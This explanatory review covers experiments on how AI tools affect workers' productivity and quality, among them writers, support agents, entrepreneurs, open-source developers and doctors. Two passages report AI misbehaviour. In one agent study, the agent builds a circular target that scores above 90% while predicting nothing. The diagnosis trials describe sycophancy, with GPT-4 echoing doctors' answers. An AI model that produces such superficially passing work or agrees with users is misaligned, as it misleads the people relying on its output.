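ChatGPT helped weaker writers most in the writing experiment. Participants with a low grade on the first task scored one to two points higher on the second if they had ChatGPT, and also saved about ten minutes. Those with a high first grade saved the same amount of time, but their grades did not change. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group, so a person's own writing skill had much less influence on the result with ChatGPT.

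The largest study to find this pattern took place in a real workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, long before ChatGPT, their company introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model. It suggested replies based on the conversation, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them.

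Two trainers could run only a few small sessions a week and the budget was limited, so agents got the assistant at different times, and managers chose the order. The agents they chose were already better, resolving 2.0 problems an hour before they had the AI, against 1.7 for those who never received it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much each agent improved after getting access, and compared this with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. This removes any fixed difference in skill between the agents, as well as seasonal effects such as the rush before a tax deadline. The comparison would still be misleading if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. With thousands of agents and many starting dates, that could hardly explain the whole effect, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

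Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The gain was about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months in the job did as well with AI as agents with more than six months did without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The assistant's training helps to explain both results. It was trained on past conversations, labelled with how each had turned out and whether the agent was one of the firm's top performers. During a chat, it could therefore offer a new agent roughly the reply that an excellent colleague might have given. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and some of this effect lasted. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before they got it. Top agents already knew most of what it could suggest. They still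 followed its suggestions more and more closely over time, although these made their conversations slightly worse.

The Procter & Gamble experiment does not clearly fit this pattern. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared employees who regularly develop products with those who seldom do, and report that AI let the second group, working alone, match pairs that included a regular developer. However, the experiment gives no sign that the less familiar employees gained more from AI. AI raised the quality of their solo work by 0.32 standard deviations and that of the regular developers by 0.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same when they worked alone, so familiarity with the task was not the same as skill.

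### In Kenya, the weaker businesses lost

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* tested AI advice on the everyday decisions of running a small business, rather than on set tasks. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The entrepreneurs were about 26 years old on average and sold goods such as food, clothes and farm produce. One, who sold coffee on foot, asked how to refuse customers who wanted to drink on credit and did not pay. The researchers measured revenue and profit in three surveys before providing the adviser and four afterwards.

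On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. The researchers then split the businesses into a weaker and a stronger half by their earlier results. The AI lowered the weaker half's results by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger half's by more than 15%. The loss is better established than the gain. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the halves. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

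Weak and strong entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar answers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that everyone got both generic tips, such as lowering prices or buying advertising, and ideas suited to their own business. The weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to act on the generic tips, which often cut into their margins.

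Otis and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results. In a first draft, they attributed the losses to weaker entrepreneurs asking about harder problems, but they dropped that account from the published version. The newer explanation rests on a fuller analysis of the messages and the changes people made, but the experiment did not randomise who followed which tip. A price cut may also do more damage to a barely profitable business than to a stronger competitor that could afford the same cut, so the weaker owners might have lost money because of the state of their businesses rather than poor judgement.

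### When does the user need skill?

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears once one asks what the user has to do with the AI's output. In the simplest case, the user just hands it in. Suppose ChatGPT's press release would earn a 5 from graders who mark from 1 to 7. A writer whose own work earns a 3 gains two points by submitting it. One who would earn a 5 gains only time, and one who would earn a 6 loses a point. If L is the grade of the AI's text and s is the grade of the writer's own, the gain is

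L − s,

which is largest for the weakest writers, and none of them needs any skill at using AI.

This describes the writing experiment well, because participants submitted ChatGPT's text almost unchanged. It also fits the support agents. Their assistant's suggestions came from the firm's best conversations, and its makers had set it to offer none when it had too little data on a problem, so new agents could usually rely on the suggestions they saw.

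The formula also implies a risk for strong performers, who benefit only if they notice when their own work is better. The top support agents apparently did not always notice, and neither did some of the roughly 100 law students in a newer trial by four Minnesota professors, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026). At the end of the trial, all the students revised their legal memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, and strong ones sometimes got worse. Part of this could have happened without AI. Some drafts score high partly through luck, such as a generous grader or a good day, and these tend to score lower the next time, while unlucky ones tend to score higher. Because every student used AI for the revision, there was no control group to show how large this effect was.

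Advice is different because the user has to choose among suggestions and carry them out. An AI adviser might give a shopkeeper ten suggestions, of which five would each raise her profit by 4% and five would each lower it by 4%. If she has time for only four, the same AI's suggestions could raise her profit by about 8% if she picks three good ones and one bad one, or lower it by about 8% if she picks one good one and three bad ones.

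On these invented figures, a shopkeeper who chose at random would break even on average. The weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs lost money, so either they chose worse than chance or most of the advice was bad for them. They may have chosen worse than chance because bad suggestions were the easiest to follow. Anyone can cut a price the same afternoon, while an idea that suits one shop may take weeks of work. Otis and colleagues also point to the user's choice of advice to explain why their results differ from earlier ones. In most previous experiments, they argue, the AI's suggestions were either nearly all helpful or nearly all harmful, so the user's judgement made little difference.

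Skilled people in the Procter & Gamble workshop also had difficulty choosing the best idea. After listing five ideas, each person or pair had to pick one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the idea that evaluators rated highest about half the time. People with AI, alone or in pairs, did so only about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People with AI still ended up with better proposals because all five of their ideas were better to begin with.

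With an AI agent, the user has to judge a whole piece of finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use the same agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They had half an hour. The task came from a real hiring test, and its trap was that the data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out.

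Without guidance, the agent tends to invent a substitute that makes the prediction circular. For example, it might label as a leaver anyone who sends few emails and attends few meetings, then train the model to predict leavers from their emails and meetings. The model scores above 90% because it reproduces the agent's own rule, but its predictions give no information about who will resign. Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

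The people who delegated most finished more of the task, but their solutions were also more likely to be invalid. Those who knew more about data science broke the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and finished less. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and more satisfied, but their work was no better. Ma and colleagues stress that these patterns need further testing, because the study had only 20 participants. Everyone had the agent, so the study can't show whether experts or novices gained more from it. It does show that a manager who counted finished sections might wrongly favour the novices, since only someone who understood the data would see that the finished model was worthless.

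So AI seems to help weaker workers most when its output is good enough to use as it stands, and stronger workers most when they have to pick out the good parts. This fits the studies, but they also differ in other ways. Noy and Zhang measured grades after half an hour, while Otis and colleagues measured profits over months, long enough for a bad decision to do real damage. The support agents also had managers who coached them every week, while a shopkeeper who mistakenly cut her prices may have had nobody to point out the mistake.

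To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group of weaker entrepreneurs all of the AI's advice and another group only the suggestions that experienced business people had approved. If only the second group did well, the first had lacked the judgement to pick out the good advice. If both did badly, the problem would be carrying out the advice, or the businesses themselves.

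## Does AI make experienced programmers faster, and is their code as good?

Programmers who have worked on the same software for years are a hard test for AI assistance. They already know most of what a chatbot could tell them about it, and they can usually see when the chatbot is wrong. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 such programmers. Their work took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterward they believed that AI had saved them time.

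### Sixteen developers and their own code

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code.

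Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and split anything longer than about two hours into parts. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After finishing each task, they submitted the change to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They then recorded the total time they had spent, including time on any corrections the reviewer had asked for.

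The measure of the effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so S = 0.19 means that a job of 100 minutes becomes a job of 119. A simple comparison of the averages gives 0.34. But the tasks that landed in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and correcting for this brings the figure down to 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.39.

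Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. Predictions also came from 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who knew the study's design and could earn money for accurate forecasts. They predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Although the developers were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down, they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it.

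### Why did the work take longer?

Most of the developers recorded their screens, and Becker and colleagues labelled 74 usable recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Waiting took only about 4% of the time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%.

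Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and so probably used it where it did not help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted. They reported that the models performed poorly on such large, complex projects. AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best, where it had least to add. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a developer with five years on a project might remember that an ugly piece of code is there because one old browser needs it. A model that removes it creates a fault that somebody then has to find.

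These explanations are plausible, but Becker and colleagues call them speculative. They rest on interviews and on comparisons between small subsets of the tasks, and the trial was too small to test them properly.

Critics, including some of the participants, argued that the result reflected the study's set-up more than the effect of AI. Some noted that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so the rest may have lost time learning it. Becker and colleagues reply that those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much, and that nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, but people may need longer than 50 hours to learn when a tool is worth using. Others pointed out that the models were improving so quickly that the result was already going out of date when it appeared in July 2025.

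The critics and METR agree that old, very large projects with strict rules are also an unusual setting for writing software. Becker and colleagues write that their data are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or on code the programmer doesn't know.

The choice of tasks is a more difficult problem. At least one developer avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk having to do without AI. The two-hour limit also favoured small fixes over large new features. If AI helps most with large tasks, the trial missed some of its benefit.

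Participants earned $150 an hour both with and without AI. Some readers objected that hourly pay gave participants no reason to hurry, but that could explain the result only if it slowed them more when they had AI.

### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, by which time many programmers had moved to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the 57 participants had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small and new. The participants worked on more than 800 tasks, and a coin toss again decided whether they could use AI on each one.

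| | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The change among the returning developers looks large, but both later intervals are consistent with AI making no difference. METR considers the new data unreliable, mostly because of how much the developers had come to like AI.

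Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, even though they would be paid $50 an hour and could choose their own tasks. The lower pay, a third of the first trial's rate, probably put people off too. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

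Developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the tasks that were slowest without AI, the remaining ones made work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time. Some developers said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between tasks done with and without AI.

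METR believes that the missing people and tasks are those that would gain most from AI, which would make the table's later figures too low. It concludes that AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, compared with a year before, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

A blogger's reanalysis of the published data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support. TFD estimated an average time saving of 6% across all the tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them an hour or more, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. If the tasks that people withheld resembled those with large predicted savings, including them would raise the average. But TFD gave no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it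 produced a large difference. The 12% saving is also modest, given that developers had expected to save at least an hour on each of those tasks.

### Companies that counted finished work

Experiments at companies had found much more favorable results. They tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that in 2022 and 2023 mainly suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. In a much-cited laboratory experiment, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot needed about 56% less time. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was basic, that the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

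The largest experiments took place in ordinary jobs. Cui and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, giving a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The experiments were noisy, and Cui and colleagues report a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. An analysis of two of the companies found that access raised the weekly number of pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the shared code) by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by 8% to 9% at Accenture.

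Pull requests are easy to count, but the count can rise without any more work getting done. A programmer who splits ten repairs across three pull requests instead of one triples her count. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. In its first trial, developers produced 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length when they could use AI. Counting lines would have shown a large rise in productivity, even though the work took 19% longer.

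The gains at the companies could still be real, because the two sets of results describe different people and measure different things. In the company experiments, less experienced developers gained most, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the gain for senior developers who knew their code well as small or undetectable. METR tested only developers of that kind, so the experiments agree better than their headlines suggest. An assistant that suggests code saves newcomers from looking up much that experienced developers already remember. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that less experienced workers gained most among customer-support agents.

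However, the finding that experience reduces the benefit predates today's agents. An agent that does a whole job may help an expert in ways that a suggested line of code cannot. *One Developer Is All You Need* notes that most studies up to mid-2026 looked at one developer with one assistant. Few looked at a person directing several agents. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the literature on coding assistants and found 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. It concludes that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple, universal claim.

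### Is the code as good?

In METR's first trial, code written with AI was about as good as code written without it, as far as Becker and colleagues could tell. Developers also spent a similar amount of time on reviewers' requests in both conditions. But these projects have very demanding reviewers, so developers had to meet the same standards whether or not they had used AI. If the AI's first draft was poor, the developer fixed it before anyone else saw it, which made the task take longer. At a company with laxer reviews, developers might finish sooner but leave the faults in the code.

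Security faults are easy to miss because a program can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, cites a test in which about 40% of the programs AI generated for security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. It also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet felt more confident about it. The 47 participants ranged from students to working programmers, and the assistant used OpenAI's Codex, a model from before ChatGPT. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

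*Lost at C* (2023), another trial from the same period, was more reassuring. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can leave a program open to attack. The students with an AI assistant made critical security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The two trials set different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. But both were small and tested models that are now outdated, so they are better evidence about people's misplaced confidence than about the security of code in 2026.

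Code also has to be easy to change, since programmers spend years adding to software that somebody else wrote. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder to change. Their 151 participants were nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a web application with AI and others without it. In the second, new participants received the resulting code at random and developed it further without AI. If assistants produced tangled code, the people who inherited it should have taken longer to extend it.

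Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of what they produced. AI had cut the median time in the first phase by about 31%, with no detectable harm to the work of the next developers. The participants were working on an application they had not seen before, which may partly explain why AI sped them up but slowed METR's developers down. But the study covered only one feature in one modest program, so it doesn't show what happens to a project after two years in which AI has written most of the changes and nobody remembers why they were made. Programmers who use AI may also understand less of the code they hand in. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a trial with 52 developers, found lower comprehension scores among those who had AI.

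For agents, the larger studies of quality rely on the records that programming leaves behind rather than on random assignment. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after agents arrived there, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. One might expect people to slack off once an agent does the typing. Awan found no sign of that. The developers' own coding effort stayed the same, they tested slightly more, and their descriptions of their changes became 77% longer. Reviews became quicker, less detailed and more lenient, but they did so in the projects without agents too, so agents are probably not the reason. (Developers in those projects may have used chatbots, which would make them an imperfect comparison.)

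Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Both assistants and agents made developers produce code faster. But after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Firms did not release as much additional software as the rise in coding would suggest.

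Suppose a team's programmers write 20 changes a week and its two senior members can review 25. With agents, the programmers write 40, but the team can still approve only 25, so the number of changes that reach customers rises by a quarter at most. If the agents' code also needs closer reading, the seniors may get through only 18, and the team delivers less than before. Chen and Stratton observed firms that had chosen to adopt AI, so other changes at those firms could explain part of the pattern. But a review bottleneck would explain why managers don't see a matching increase in finished software even when programmers write code faster.

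### What agents now do unaided

By the time of the first METR trial, agents could do a good part of the work without a human. Becker and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from several of the same projects on its own. It often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. No maintainer would have accepted the result, but a developer could have finished the work.

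METR tracks such progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its test tasks, usually by paying people to do them, and then fits a curve relating this human time to an AI's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI can run. The chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

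In March 2025, while METR's 16 developers were working on tasks that averaged two hours, the best models had a horizon of about one hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a higher figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra.

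The exact number is less certain than the trend, because METR mostly had to estimate the human times for the new tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

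METR's task results don't show that an agent can now replace three days of work by one of its 16 developers. The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, much like a freelancer on the first day. A maintainer with five years on the project would often finish sooner, and could do work that can't be done from the instructions alone. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and, in the older set, automatic scoring. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

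Figures from inside the AI companies suggest that this matters a great deal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about work their own staff gave to AI. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark results for the same success rate were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam, an author and investor, was arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and staff may give AI their messiest problems, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The 16 developers had a similar experience with models that did well on tidy tests but much less well on a real, established project.

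METR's November report also included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at tasks like these too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Much of a senior programmer's work calls for judgement, such as deciding which features a project needs, or turning down a change that passes every test but will make the code harder to maintain.

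## Do doctors diagnose simulated cases better with a language model?

In late 2023, 50 American doctors each spent an hour on written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4, and they scored only about 2 percentage points higher than those who couldn't. GPT-4 scored far higher than the doctors when it worked on the same cases alone. Later trials, with other tools and harder cases, found gains of 7 to 28 points.

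### Access to GPT-4 changed little

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine, about half of them still in specialist training. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. A randomly chosen half also had ChatGPT with GPT-4, but no training in prompting it. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

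For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 awarded points for each part. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, so a score of 76% does not mean a doctor diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt that the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than doctors without GPT-4, but the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30) because GPT-4 made only three attempts at each of six cases.

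*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first idea when GPT-4 disagreed, but the trial tested neither explanation.

The same group also ran a trial on treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. Suppose a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung. The best next step may be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, another kind of scan if she is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, or repeated imaging if she has a short time to live. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through five such cases, receiving the information in stages.

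Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than the control group, which took eleven and a half minutes. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier version, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, that the marking scheme gave points for every reasonable action a panel of experts could think of, and that nobody was likely to mention them all. The low scores are therefore not a sign of bad care.

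This scheme did not penalize wrong answers, so writing more could only help. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, the gain shrank to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may overcorrect, because an answer that covers more of the right steps will be longer. In a separate check for dangerous advice, graders saw a potential for severe harm in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of the others.

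The treatment trial included some diagnostic questions, and doctors with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher on those too (interval 3 to 21), so GPT-4 may not help only with treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, notes that the two trials also differed in the information doctors received and in the scoring.

### A second opinion on every case

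A year after the first trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors the same six cases and used the same scoring, but changed the AI's role. They customised GPT-4 to analyse each case itself and comment on where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. In the "AI-first" group, doctors pasted the case into the chat and could read the AI's opinion before they answered. In the "AI-second" group, doctors answered using the usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and could revise those answers.

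The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, against 75% with the usual resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. (Its median was about 90%, the figure that the paper's abstract gives.)

This trial had no separate control group, so the 75% is the average of the AI-second group's first answers. Comparing the AI-first group with those answers is fair because doctors were randomly assigned to the groups, and the difference was 9.9 points (interval 4.7 to 15). The AI-second group's rise of 6.8 points is harder to interpret because those doctors had a second look at every case, and some might have improved their answers without AI.

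The order also affected the AI, even though it was instructed to form its own view before considering the doctor's. In a sample of cases where it had received the doctor's answers, its list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with 3% for a doctor's independent diagnoses when it had seen only the case. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the AI's view before sharing her own.

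*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a much larger gain from a trial in Pakistan. The researchers trained 60 doctors to use AI, then gave a randomly chosen half access to a language model on top of the usual resources. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

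According to LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works, the model was GPT-4o and the training lasted 20 hours, including practice in recognising the AI's mistakes. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But the doctors did better in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI missed. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o improved doctors' performance on written cases.

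### What kidney specialists did with GPT-5's suggestions

Unlike these results, a trial in nephrology (kidney medicine) shows how individual answers changed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 doctors as unpaid volunteers. Most were in France, and three quarters were kidney specialists. Each could do up to ten difficult cases. Doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as right if it included the correct one.

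The 44 doctors in the control group answered without AI or other resources. The 53 in the AI group answered first, then read a suggestion that OpenAI's GPT-5 had produced beforehand, and could revise their answer. They could not ask GPT-5 questions.

| | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Control group | 37.2% |
| AI group, before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group, after the suggestion | 57.5% |
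| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

GPT-5's suggestions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with the control group. The intervals for accuracy were 31.6% to 43.0% in the control group and 51.3% to 63.5% in the AI group. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups took about the same time.

Within the AI group, scores rose by 32 points, but this figure probably exaggerates the benefit. Before they saw any suggestions, these doctors scored 12 points lower than the control group, despite random assignment. They had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), and they may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could change. If they were simply weaker, the 20-point difference between the groups understates how much GPT-5 helped them, but if they were holding back, their initial score of 25.4% understates what they could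 do alone.

In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these cases (48%). In the other 93, they read the correct diagnosis and still submitted a wrong answer. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that doctors' ability to recognise a good suggestion may limit their performance more than the model's accuracy does. They cite interviews in which doctors describe checking an AI's output against their own reasoning, which protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice.

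Wrong suggestions did little harm in this study. Of the 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion, a rate of 1.5% with an interval from almost zero to 7.9%. However, the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, because the paper's percentages imply that the AI group gave about 268 answers, of which about 68 were right at first. Doctors who were right at first may therefore have seen a wrong suggestion far fewer than 69 times. Trials such as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* test the effect of wrong suggestions more directly by giving doctors AI advice that contains errors.

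### Why did the trials disagree?

The gain from AI depends on how much better the AI is than the doctors, and on how much of that advantage reaches their answers:

gain = (AI alone − control group) × share of the gap closed.

The last column below shows how much of the gap in scores between the control group and the AI alone was closed by doctors using AI. For example, if the control group scores 60% and the AI alone scores 80%, doctors who score 70% with AI have closed half the gap. The shares are based on adjusted differences where the papers give them. They are rough because some of the scores for the AI alone come from only a few attempts.

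| | Control group | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 10% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment, GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% | about 80% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% | about 60% |
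| Qazi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | 83% | about 70% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | about 50% |

Some gains were so large because the cases were difficult. In the Pakistani and nephrology trials, the AI alone scored about 40 points higher than the control group, so doctors could gain a lot even if they missed much of its advice. The difference can be extreme for beginners. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students in which one case was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Nobody in the control group put the right diagnosis first, but 85% of the students with a language model did. Difficulty doesn't explain the small gain in the first trial, where GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group but the doctors using it gained only 2.

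The use of an older model in the first trial doesn't explain the difference in results either. On the same six cases, the customised GPT-4 tested by Everett and colleagues scored about as well on its own as the first trial's GPT-4, but doctors who used the customised version gained 7 to 10 points.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The first trial's interval extends up to 8 points, so it includes the AI-second group's 6.8-point gain. The AI-first group's 9.9-point gain is above the interval, but that estimate is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

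The nephrology trial compared GPT-5 with no assistance, and a search engine might have provided some of the same help. A trial with rare diseases gives an idea of how much. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 76 Chinese doctors diagnosed five cases each from their own knowledge and were right about 12% of the time. They then reconsidered the same cases. The control group could search the internet and reached 28.0%. The other group could also use RaDaR, a language model that the researchers had trained on rare diseases and made small enough for a hospital to run itself. That group reached 49.4%, 21 points higher than the control group (interval 11 to 32), in about the same time.

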